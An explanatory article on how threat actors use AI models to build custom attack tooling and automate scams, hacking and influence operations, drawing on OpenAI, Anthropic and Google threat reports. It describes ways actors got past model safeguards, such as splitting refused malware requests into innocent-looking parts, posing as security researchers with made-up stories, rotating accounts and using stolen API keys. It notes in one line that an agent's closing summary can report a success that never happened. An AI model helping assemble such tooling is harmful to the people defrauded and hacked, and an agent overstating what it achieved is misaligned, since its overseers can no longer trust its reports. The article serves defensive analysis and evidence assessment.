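# How threat actors use AI models to build custom tools and automate their operations, and how far the automation is confirmed

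## Threat actors, general AI models and the reports that describe them

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or prepares hacking, fraud, covert influence or similar harmful activity. The term comes from computer security, where investigators often know what someone did well before they know who it was. General AI models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, translate, answer questions and write text or computer programs for almost anyone who signs up, including threat actors. Some threat actors only want an email without mistakes, while others want software that would take over part of their daily work. By 2025, a few were letting a model do some of that work itself, on victims' computers.

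Most of the public evidence comes from providers, the companies that run the models. A provider can read what an actor typed and what the model answered, but it usually cannot see what the actor did next. Providers can therefore document that an actor asked for an automated system much more easily than they can document that the system worked.

### Who the actors are

State-linked groups work for a government or in its interest, often as spies. The five in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) were Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea and Forest Blizzard from Russia. Microsoft chose these names, and the second word of each indicates the country. Other companies use their own names, so one group may have several. Anthropic labels the actors it tracks with the letters GTG, for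 "Generative Threat Group", followed by a number.

Criminals want money. Several of those described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Scam compounds, many of them in Cambodia, run fraud like an office business, with departments and supervisors. Influence firms sell covert political persuasion. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, and concluded that the sites' politics changed with the customer. Hacktivists break into systems for a political cause. The one Anthropic investigated in 2026 was a single French speaker who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks.

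These types overlap. Anthropic attributed one system for monitoring Chinese dissidents, with medium confidence, to a contractor with government clients. It also identified two operators in an espionage campaign as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

### The repeated work of a campaign

A campaign is a connected series of actions by one threat actor toward one aim, and much of it is routine office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The staff bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A man who followed the link met a flirtatious "receptionist", who moved him to the messaging app Telegram. There a "mentor" took over and pressed him to complete "missions" that each cost more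 than the last. Finally, the staff invented one more large fee, which they called the kill, and blocked him once he had paid all he could. OpenAI calls this pattern ping (make contact), zing (stir up emotion) and sting (take the money).

The next man then went through the same stages. Chinese-speaking supervisors needed translations to talk to Indonesian-speaking workers, and someone had to write a daily report giving an expected "kill" value for every target. An actor's operational workflow is the sequence of tasks repeated in this way, from choosing targets to using the results. Hackers also have a workflow, in which they look for weak systems, break in, then copy and sort the data. Propagandists pick a story, slant it, publish it under a false name and count the views.

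Repetitive work is worth automating, and criminals can buy or download ready-made programs for some of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers a growing underground market in AI tools made for crime. Custom tooling means the scripts, programs or pipelines an actor makes for its own workflow. A pipeline links several scripts or model calls so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. LKM's pipeline fed real news stories to Claude, which returned slanted versions in a fixed format that the firm's websites could publish automatically.

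Few threat actors seem to have built their operations from scratch with AI. Those described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) repeatedly added it to existing workflows.

### Three ways of using a general model

In a chat window, a person types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. The person has to send any email the model writes, and has to copy out any code, run it and report errors back to the model. The five state-linked groups of 2024 mostly used models this way. OpenAI found them looking up public information, translating, checking code for errors and asking for simple scripts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a recruitment fraudster who pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would.

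A programming interface, or API, lets the actor's own software call the model. The software sends text, receives the answer and passes it on without anyone needing to read either. The "receptionist" in the Indonesian romance scam was at first a chatbot of this kind. Malware can also make such calls. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a program that the Russian state-backed group APT28 was using against Ukraine. On a victim's machine, the program requested commands from a model to collect documents and system information, then ran whatever commands the model returned. The model was Qwen, reached through the hosting platform Hugging Face, so the requests did not go through Google's Gemini.

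Software identifies itself to an API with a key, a kind of long password that thieves value. The hacktivist of 2026 ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys. Traffic sent with a stolen key looks to the provider at first as if it came from the key's rightful owner.

An agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses tools to reach a goal. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, repeating this until it finishes or somebody stops it. Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to programmers, is an agent. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used it against other people's networks, where it searched for ways in, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic said at least 17 organisations were potentially affected within a month.

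Agents vary widely in autonomy, meaning how much of the work they do without a human directing or approving each step. Some actors in Anthropic's 2026 cases chose every target themselves and had Claude carry out the commands. Others left groups of agents working on several victims in parallel for hours or days.

One campaign may combine all of this. In the romance scam, workers typed into ChatGPT while the automated chatbot handled other conversations. OpenAI also found actors moving between companies' models at different points in a workflow. The kind of access also affects the evidence, because a provider can see more of an attack when its own model issues the commands.

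### How a provider finds misuse, and what it does then

Much of the first search for misuse is automatic. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check users' requests for signs of harm and check Claude's answers before or after the user receives them. It also uses software that summarizes large numbers of conversations, so that investigators can look for patterns without reading everything. OpenAI's investigators use the company's own models to follow up leads.

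A single request often doesn't show whether a user is malicious, because fraudsters also ask for translations, code fixes and help building websites, as many ordinary users do. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" and says that it looks at patterns of behaviour over time instead of isolated exchanges. In one of its 2025 cases, a Russian-speaking developer used a small number of accounts and kept returning to the same pieces of code, which looked like steady development. In another, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

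Tips from outsiders also help companies find threat actors. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Threat actors also expose themselves by mistake. An Iranian state group once pasted a script into Gemini that still contained the address of its control server and the encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used both to disrupt the wider campaign.

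A social network typically notices an influence operation when the posts are already circulating, whereas an AI provider such as Anthropic may see it while its operators are still writing the plan. Once the operation goes live, the social network has the better view, because the provider has no records of what an actor does outside its service (off-platform activity). To follow that activity, Anthropic relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

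AI companies usually respond by banning the accounts. Google also disables the projects and other assets that an actor has set up on its services. Investigators then use what they learned to update the classifiers, and sometimes to train the model, so that the next attempt is refused. They may also share indicators of compromise with other companies and sometimes with governments. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let others check whether an attack affected them. Anthropic publishes some of these indicators in its reports, and in the ShinyHunters cases it also contacted victims.

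A ban does not always end the activity. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that resold access to Claude in countries Anthropic does not serve, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. That system ran on models installed in Mali, and the ban did not affect it.

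### How a published case study is built

Through 2025 and into 2026, OpenAI wrote its case studies under the headings Actor, Behavior, Completions (the model's outputs) and Impact. In the scam it named "False Witness", the actor was a group of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as American law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. The behaviour section covers the group's advertisements, invented lawyers and demands for advance fees. The completions were mostly translations of messages to and from victims, along with forged documents such as a New York bar membership card. Under Impact, OpenAI reported that the scammers' own messages suggested some victims had lost thousands of dollars. It could not verify that figure, though the FBI had issued a public warning about the scheme.

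The meaning of "impact" varies with the type of case. In scam cases it tends to mean money. In the hacking cases of October 2025, OpenAI used the heading to report the accounts it had closed and its judgement that the model had given the actors nothing they could not have found in public sources. That judgement concerns uplift, the difference between what actors achieved with AI and what they would have achieved without it. For influence operations, OpenAI and Anthropic measure reach on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Its six categories range from content that stays within one community on one platform to the widest public exposure.

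Anthropic's layout is looser. Most cases in its first collection, from spring 2025, have an actor profile, a section on tactics and techniques, and a statement of impact. The August 2025 case of the criminal who used Claude Code instead starts with a summary and key findings, then describes the stages of the attack and Claude's part in each, and ends with the countermeasures. Many of the 2026 cases follow a similar order and add a list of indicators. OpenAI has also changed its headings. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has middle sections titled "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity". The second is much longer because the operation centred on a sham research institute whose website consisted largely of copied articles, and ChatGPT had mainly supplied posts to promote it.

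### The reports since 2024

OpenAI began reporting on threat actors on 14 February 2024, when it and Microsoft described five state-linked groups. At the time, OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. In May it published its first collection of cases of influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). More collections followed every few months, and by October 2025 the company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks.

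Google's threat intelligence group published its first analysis, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, on 29 January 2025. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the analysis covered state-sponsored hackers from more than 20 countries and found that they had obtained no novel techniques from Gemini. The group published updates in November 2025 and in February and May 2026. The May update, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), draws on users' conversations and on the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that helps organisations after a break-in, so some of its evidence comes from the victims' side.

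Anthropic's first collection is titled "March 2025", although the company posted it on 23 April. Reports followed in August and November. In September 2026, Anthropic published a much longer report on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That report covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

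OpenAI, by contrast, turned to shorter publications on single subjects in 2026. In June it reported on two groups of accounts, likely from China, that had tried to sway American debates about AI and technology policy. Its August post covered only the sham institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covered one Russian case and one Iranian case. The Russian case involved another front organisation, this time in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the organisation's local researchers apparently did not know who employed them.

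These publications describe selected cases, not random samples. Anthropic wrote that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. In 2025 it chose cases that clearly illustrated new trends, though it also called them representative of wider patterns. Counting the cases in such reports therefore can't show how common the conduct is. One of the few figures on frequency is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them, but this ratio doesn't give the number of scammers.

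## What threat actors ask models to build

Threat actors who want custom tooling ask a model for software to run in their own operations, usually many times. For example, a scammer who asks a model to translate messages one at a time has to make a new request for each, but may never have to type another if the model writes a program that translates every incoming message.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that threat actors, like everyone else, use models most often for research and troubleshooting. Other actors want text, sometimes in bulk. One influence operation that OpenAI reported in June 2025, probably run from China, used ChatGPT to write comments under its own TikTok videos. It generated 220 comments for a video smearing a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed 199. The operators were getting text rather than a reusable tool, so they needed a new batch for the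 next video.

Some requests are harder to classify. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user, likely in China, who asked ChatGPT for the concept of a social media monitoring system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons", store them and send warnings. ChatGPT returned about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, with no ideas for collecting it. The user got nothing to run, so this is better counted as advice. Another group in the same publication had ChatGPT extract usernames from text and format data for worksheets, which the model did itself without building a tool.

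Instruction files, by contrast, belong with custom tooling even though they are plain text and not code. An agent that reads the same file at the start of every session will work in much the same way each time, as if it were following a program. Anthropic found influence operators who reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Others kept lists of banned words inside their agents.

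### From a code fragment to a framework of agents

The smallest request is for a code fragment, a few lines that do one thing and are of little use alone. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who built Windows malware this way. The actor opened a ChatGPT account, held one conversation about one small improvement, abandoned the account and opened another. The actor asked for help with a faulty web request and for code that would send them an alert when the malware had infected a new computer.

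OpenAI's automated systems detected the activity although no single conversation contained the whole program. The malware was disguised as a popular video game add-on. It was likely in circulation, since samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. But OpenAI saw no sign that it had spread widely.

Threat actors also ask for larger scripts that join existing tools. These mostly start other programs or services and pass data between them. The operators behind a 2026 campaign against American data centres asked ChatGPT for code to automate logging in and to manage interactions across several social media platforms. OpenAI thinks they were a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The platforms already provided the accounts and comment boxes, and the operators wanted to use them all with less manual work. OpenAI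 reported the request but did not say whether the code ever ran. A Chinese-language phishing group had made a similar request in 2025, for scripts built around existing scanning programs.

LKM's system for slanting news stories is a pipeline, the next size up, with Claude as one of the steps. The hacktivist of 2026 went further and, working alone, used Claude to build a complete search platform for stolen personal data. It was meant to let visitors look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic found that the platform could import leaked records, match them with one another and rank the results, and that it included software tests.

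Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT27, a hacking group linked to China, had used Gemini to speed up work on a management application, probably for a network of relay devices that hides where an attack comes from. Nothing in Google's account suggests that the finished application needed Gemini to run.

The largest request is for a framework that directs several agents. The hacktivist also had one, which gave sub-agents separate jobs such as reconnaissance, code review and checking other models' findings. Anthropic reported that several intrusion campaigns used such frameworks. Instead of asking a model to build one, actors can download frameworks for attack agents that developers have published. Several of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report ran on these or on modified copies.

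A small request can be more dangerous than a large one. A code fragment may be the last missing piece of working malware, while a whole pipeline may produce articles that hardly anyone reads. The size of a request matters more for what the provider can learn from it, because a person who asks for a complete platform has to describe its purpose, while someone who asks about a faulty web request does not.

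### Refused requests and harmless-looking parts

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned several ChatGPT accounts it connected to one Russian-speaking operator. The accounts appeared to belong to criminal groups, because OpenAI saw their users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. The operator was working on malware to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, evade antivirus programs and control a victim's computer remotely.

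ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious software, such as a keylogger, which records what someone types. The operator therefore asked mostly for parts, including code to convert programs into another format, read data saved by a browser, and package files and send them off. OpenAI wrote that the operator "then likely assembled" the parts into malicious workflows. It inferred this step, because it had records only of the parts. Its models did not run any of the tools, and it could not verify anything that happened outside its service.

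Splitting a tool into parts requires knowing which parts it needs and how they fit together. The Russian-speaking operator seems to have had that knowledge. Many of the requests required detailed knowledge of Windows and several rounds of debugging. Others were for simple chores, such as generating large numbers of passwords or filling in job applications by script.

OpenAI's summary of its October cases described the activity as generally involving "otherwise innocuous requests". That description seems too mild for some of the Russian-speaking operator's requests, which the same publication lists as including code for bypassing Windows' built-in security warnings and extracting passwords from browsers. OpenAI describes the models as refusing a narrower set of requests, those that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate application. Requests for code that extracts saved passwords can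 fall outside that set, because password manager developers and data recovery specialists may need such code too.

OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts in the same period. Many of the accounts were active within the same short periods, which made the work look organised. Each account seems to have kept to one narrow job, such as converting browser extensions from Google's Chrome to Apple's Safari or setting up private network connections on Windows servers. The users also generated a sample privacy policy for Apple's App Store. Each of these tasks is normal for a software developer on its own, but the users also drafted phishing emails in Korean that resembled messages from government offices or financial companies, and worked on scripts to extract saved passwords.

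Technical traces in this case overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix about a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions. The language, working hours and topics were consistent with what security researchers know of North Korean groups, but OpenAI could not independently attribute the activity to them. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious binaries (the finished programs) in the campaign Trellix described. It thought the same people might have been using ChatGPT while they prepared their malware on other companies' platforms.

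The evidence connects the accounts to the Korean campaign more firmly than it connects ChatGPT's code to the campaign's malware. OpenAI's finding also covers only its own models. The operators may have written the programs by hand or with another company's model, and OpenAI can't tell which from its records.

### False résumés from a looping script

OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a group that applied for remote technology jobs under false identities. OpenAI could not determine where the group's members were, but their behaviour matched schemes that others have publicly attributed to North Korea. Earlier that year, OpenAI had described such actors using its models to create false job applicants by hand. In the June report, they were trying to automate part of the work with looping scripts, which repeat the same steps for every item on a list.

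For each application, the actors combined a job description, a skills template and an invented person's profile to produce a tailored résumé with a consistent work history, education and references. The core operators also asked how to build tools to manage and track the applications. OpenAI cautiously described "some degree of automated generation".

Other parts of the scheme still depended on people. OpenAI distinguished the core operators from a second set of users, probably contractors, who used ChatGPT to help with individual applications. The actors also had the model answer interview questions in real time and complete coding assignments. They sought very small tools too, including code to move a computer's mouse automatically or keep the machine awake. The actors recruited people in the United States to receive company laptops, and these tools may have helped them operate the laptops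 remotely.

OpenAI could see that the scripts had produced résumés, because ChatGPT wrote them. It could not assess whether the schemes succeeded, because that would have required information from others, presumably including the employers.

### The dual-use problem

Much of the software that threat actors request is dual-use, meaning the same code has both legitimate and harmful applications. For example, office workers also use programs that keep a laptop awake.

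| What the actor requested | An ordinary use | Apparent use in the case |
|---|---|---|
| A script that fits résumés to job descriptions | Applying for many jobs with a true work history | Applying under invented identities |
| Code that reads passwords saved in a browser | Moving them to a password manager | Stealing them |
| Code that logs in to several social media platforms | Running a company's official accounts | Running accounts that pose as Americans |
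| Code that sends an alert when an event occurs | Learning that a server has failed | Learning that malware has reached a new victim |

The code in the two right-hand columns could be identical. In the résumé case, the deception was in the work history the actors fed into the script. OpenAI wrote that many of the Korean-language requests could be entirely legitimate but "take on a different significance when repurposed by a threat actor".

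A provider that refused all such requests would turn away many ordinary programmers, as well as security testers, whom clients hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Testers need much of the same software as criminals do. Google Threat Intelligence Group has often found threat actors telling Gemini to act as a security expert, sometimes with a made-up story about a device they were researching.

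One option is to check the customer as well as the code. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people who defend computer systems keep using its models for riskier dual-use work, though verification is less useful when someone else is using a customer's stolen key. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks some activities as they happen, such as developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

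In each of its three cases, OpenAI had evidence besides the code. The Russian-speaking users had posted about their activities on Telegram, the Korean-language accounts had drafted phishing emails and had technical traces in common with a known campaign, and the job applicants had made up their backgrounds. Without such evidence, readers may disagree about whether the requested components are meant for an attack or for ordinary software. An actor who asks only for ordinary code and leaves no other traces may never appear in a provider's report.

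### How common requests for attack tools are

The count of such requests comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards flagged some of the accounts, and its investigators found others. The 832 are a subset of the accounts it banned for such activity in that year, chosen because their records held enough detail about what the users had done.

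Anthropic produced a summary of each account's activity. The study matched the methods described in these summaries to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at different stages, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. The study recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

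The most common technique was what MITRE calls "Develop Capabilities", which appeared in 574 accounts (69%). Of these, 560 (67.3% of the total) fell under malware development. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter write-up of the study, describes these 560 as users who prepared for attacks with AI, "such as writing malware".

"Attack tooling" is a fairer label for the 67.3% than "malware" because the category is broader. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* covers anything an attacker makes instead of buying, downloading or stealing it, including security certificates and programs that exploit a weakness. MITRE's narrower entry on malware also includes "malware components", such as tools for use after a break-in and software that disguises other programs. Guru and colleagues give examples of what they saw that include custom scripts and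 automated account management as well as more plainly malicious code.

The figure presumably counts an account whether its user asked for one fragment or spent months on a framework. It also does not show whether a tool worked or whether anyone used it on a victim.

Guru and colleagues use "832 accounts" and "832 actors" interchangeably, but one actor can hold many accounts. The Russian-speaking developer in the ScopeCreep case opened a new ChatGPT account for every small change. If someone did the same with Claude and the study treated each account separately, it would have counted that person many times. Conversely, several people may share an account.

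The highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used the broad tactic that includes tool development at about the same rate, so asking for tools does not single out the most dangerous users. Lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered, was a better sign of risk. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for this, and their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

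Tool development, categorized as "Develop Capabilities", also fell 12% between the first and second halves of the year, while searches for user accounts on victims' systems rose 8.9%. The paper interprets this as a modest shift from building standalone malware to getting help during attacks.

### What the rise in risk scores measures

In the study's best-known result, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic usually gives these figures as 33% and 56%. The risk scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the threat the actor seems to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor wanted, and the observed or potential impact.

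Guru and colleagues add these components together. Risk formulas in computer security often multiply them instead, so a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. With addition, an actor who has developed working malware still gets a substantial score even if nobody knows of a victim. That makes sense for a company that wants to catch people early. But a higher score doesn't prove that an attack succeeded, and Guru and colleagues warn against reading the scores as predictions of success.

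The rise to 56% means that Anthropic found a larger share of the selected accounts worrying. Better detection may explain part of the rise, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also points to more users asking for help operating inside victims' networks, which is some evidence of a real change in behaviour. Both may have contributed, but the published percentages don't show how much each did.

The paper goes further and says that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing. Its evidence is mainly the rise in the share, which can happen even if the number stays the same or falls.

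### Why banned accounts do not represent all attackers

The study includes only attackers who used Claude, whose accounts Anthropic noticed, judged malicious and banned, and whose records were detailed enough to analyse. It leaves out attackers who use no AI and those who use only other companies' models or models they run on their own computers.

These filters probably select for people who ask for attack tools. Anthropic's safeguards screen for malware, among other things, and a long programming session leaves much more detail to match with ATT&CK than a request to translate one polite email, even if the email is phishing.

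A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a model, and 300 ask for attack tools while 700 ask only for text. If the provider catches 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, it bans 180 toolmakers and 70 others. Toolmakers then make up 72% of the banned accounts but only 30% of the attackers. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real detection rates, and Anthropic may not know them either, since it can't count the accounts it missed.

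The study's population also leaned towards programming because about 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, and people tend to use such a tool to write programs. Google's observation that adversaries mostly do research and troubleshooting does not necessarily conflict with the 67.3%. Google described the most common kind of use and gave no percentage, whereas Guru and colleagues counted accounts in which a technique appeared at all. For example, an attacker who asked Claude for one script and a hundred explanations would fit both descriptions.

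## From a request to a tool in use: levels of confirmation

An actor who asks a model for an automated phishing system may drop the idea the same day or may be using the system to send thousands of emails a month later. The provider's chat records can look the same in both cases. To compare claims about AI-built tools, readers need to know how much the evidence for each claim confirms, from a request to a tool in use.

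The scale below has five levels. It is not an industry standard and serves only to sort the evidence here.

| Level | Meaning | What would prove it | Who could hold the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asked for | The actor asked a model for the tool or a part of it | The request | The provider |
| 2. Produced | The model returned something usable | The answer, and a test showing that it works | The provider |
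| 3. Assembled | The actor put together a tool that runs | A copy of the tool | The actor, a company hosting the actor's files, or a security company that finds a copy |
| 4. Used in a campaign | The actor ran the tool on real targets | Emails, infected computers or published posts | Victims, security companies and social networks |
| 5. Shown to have worked | The tool did what the actor intended | Stolen data, payments or other results | Victims, banks, employers and police |

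A level describes what outsiders can show, which may be less than what happened. A tool confirmed only at level 1 may have worked without anyone outside the group knowing.

Google Threat Intelligence Group used a simpler division in November 2025. It listed five malware families with AI features and marked each as "Experimental" or "Observed in operations". It marked three as observed in operations, including the APT28 program that requested its commands from Qwen. "Observed in operations" corresponds to level 4. It means that someone used the malware, but does not indicate what the malware achieved.

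### What counts as proof

Providers can document level 1 easily. Level 2 is harder because code can look right and still fail. A provider could run the code, but often the best evidence is the user's next message, which may contain an error report or a request for another feature. OpenAI wrote that the Russian-speaking malware developer of October 2025 had used ChatGPT to generate "working code", but it did not explain how it knew that the code worked.

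At level 3 a security company may know more than the provider, because it can take a captured program apart. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found samples of PROMPTFLUX, a program meant to evade antivirus software by having Gemini rewrite its code. Google could tell from the samples that the tool was unfinished, which chat records alone might not have revealed. Its developer had switched off the self-rewriting function, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a device.

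Evidence for level 4 usually comes from the people and companies targeted. Sometimes a provider can also find its model's output in public. OpenAI did this with Stop News, a Russian influence operation whose operators asked ChatGPT for descriptions of video scenes, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. A TikTok video praising Russia's Africa Corps then appeared with pictures that matched the descriptions. OpenAI could show that the descriptions had been used in making a published video, but not which service had made the pictures.

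What counts as success at level 5 depends on the tool's purpose. A password stealer works if it delivers passwords, while a phishing system must get people to open the link, so sending the emails isn't enough.

Proof at a high level also covers the levels below it, but only for the tool, not for the model's part in making it. If investigators find a program on a victim's computer, somebody must have built it, but an actor can ask ChatGPT for a program, dislike the answer and write the whole thing by hand. To attribute the tool to the model, investigators need evidence that connects the model's answer to the finished program.

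### From "they asked" to "they automated"

When a provider reports that an actor asked for automation, readers may conclude that the actor automated the work. That conclusion follows if five premises hold, and each is open to an objection.

1. *The actor asked for a tool that would automate part of the work.* People also ask about tools they are not building. One ChatGPT user, likely connected to a Chinese government entity, wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give warning of travel by Uyghurs classed as high-risk. OpenAI noted that the user asked only for the proposal. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that threat actors were "beginning to show interest" in building agentic tools, which may mean no more than research.

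2. *The model supplied the tool, or enough of it to be useful.* The model may have refused or given general advice. It may also have supplied nine parts out of ten, with the missing one being the hardest.

3. *The actor turned the answer into a tool that runs.* The actor may never join the fragments, and many ordinary software projects end at this point too. The actor may also have finished the tool with code from another model, in which case the first model contributed less than its records suggest.

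4. *The actor used the tool in a campaign.* Some people build tools to test an idea, impress an employer or find a buyer. Google Threat Intelligence Group listed PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that has a model write its malicious scripts while it runs, as experimental because it was a proof of concept.

5. *The tool took over the work it was meant to do.* It may have crashed, written to the wrong people or needed so much correction that a person was still doing most of the job.

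Each step between a request and a working tool adds doubt. Suppose that an actor has certainly asked for a tool, and that each of the four remaining steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has happened. The chance that the model produced something usable is then 80%. The chance that the actor also assembled the tool is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance that the actor went on to use it in a campaign is about 51%, and the chance that it also worked is about 41%. So even when every step is likely, the whole chain can be more likely than not to have failed somewhere.

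The 80% is invented, and nobody has measured the real rates. Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did, so the figures can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent. For the whole chain to be 80% likely, each step would have to be about 95% likely. If one step is 50% likely and the other three stay at 80%, the whole chain is about 26% likely.

New evidence can reduce the number of uncertain steps. If a security company observes the tool in use, only whether it worked remains uncertain, and the estimate returns to 80%.

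One could reasonably set the figures higher, because the work is often feasible. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants. Starting from each person's email address, they collected personal information through web searches and automatically generated a tailored email. People clicked almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails, and personalizing each message cost about three cents. Neither the price nor the limits of the models would have stopped an actor who wanted such a system in 2026.

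Threat actors now also commonly use AI. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, who added that the actors' "operations have benefited". In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that threat actors were increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks made up of several agents.

These are good reasons to expect that some requests for automation lead to working systems, and to expect it more than in 2025, but they don't show which requests do. Hultquist was also talking about AI use "in some capacity", which would include an actor who has a model translate emails one by one and hasn't automated anything.

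### Chat records and agent records

When a model writes a program in a chat window, the provider's record contains the program's text but doesn't show whether the program later ran, crashed or reached a victim.

Users reveal some of what happens outside the conversation. Someone who pastes in an error message has probably run the code at least once. A user who asks how to handle a thousand replies may have already sent many emails, or may only be planning to.

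An agent's records contain more, because the model has to receive the output of each command. They may include an attempt to log in to a company's server and the server's reply that the login succeeded. Evidence like this can reach level 4 or 5 without help from the victim. Anthropic had such evidence in the August 2025 case of the criminal who used Claude Code.

Agent records also have gaps. The computer the agent connects to may be the actor's own test machine. A program the agent wrote can keep running after the session ends, when the provider no longer receives its output. The agent's closing summary can include a success that never happened, so it is weaker evidence than the raw output from the computer.

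When an actor's software calls a model through an API, the provider can often tell that a script is running, because the requests arrive in the same format and faster than a person could type. The provider can't see what the software does with the answers. If the software calls another company's model, the first provider can't see any of this activity.

By 2026, some published cases had reached the upper levels. In one, which ITPro reported from Google's research, AI agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

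### A phishing group seen by three companies

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects them with activity that two security companies had tracked, Proofpoint under the name UNK_DropPitch and Volexity under the name UTA0388.

The connection rests partly on the email address that was reportedly used both to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. The accounts' users were also interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI considered these interests consistent with work for Chinese intelligence. Its report links to the findings of both security companies, so OpenAI knew their conclusions when it reached the same ones.

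The users had ChatGPT write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. The emails followed a formula, usually a short, very polite message from an invented academic or industry contact, and the users then asked for changes of tone or regional vocabulary. OpenAI described the results as ready to send, although the users left implausible contact details in some signatures.

The users also wanted help with malware, mostly with a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider run commands on someone else's computer. Some details of their code overlapped with malware that Proofpoint calls HealthKick and Volexity calls GOVERSHELL. OpenAI thought this suggested that they had tried to use its models to develop their main malware. It considered them competent but unsophisticated, because they discussed the finer points of encryption but then protected their traffic with a simple fixed key. Proofpoint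 also found a fixed key in HealthKick, but this shortcut is common, so the match is only weak evidence of a connection.

In the request most relevant to automation, the users researched how a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models anyone can download, might automate mass phishing. The system would analyse web pages, compile a list of email addresses and write to each person about something likely to interest them. OpenAI said this resembled exploratory work, and could not confirm whether the users had gone ahead or, if so, which model they had used.

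OpenAI was less careful in a table in the full October report, where it listed among the cluster's activities "automating end-to-end target discovery" and generating the messages with an outside model. Someone who read only the table could conclude that the system existed, but in the text OpenAI confirms only that the users looked into it.

#### What Proofpoint saw

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* reports that in April and May 2025 the group posed as an investment firm that wanted to collaborate and emailed analysts at large investment banks who covered Taiwan's semiconductor companies. The emails led to HealthKick or, in late May, to an even simpler program for controlling a computer remotely.

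Proofpoint watched the operators make typing errors while using the simpler program, and concluded that a person was probably entering the commands by hand. The program was also crude, and treated its own server's greeting as a command. This is good evidence against automation at that stage of the attack in late May, but it doesn't show how the group wrote its emails, then or later in the summer.

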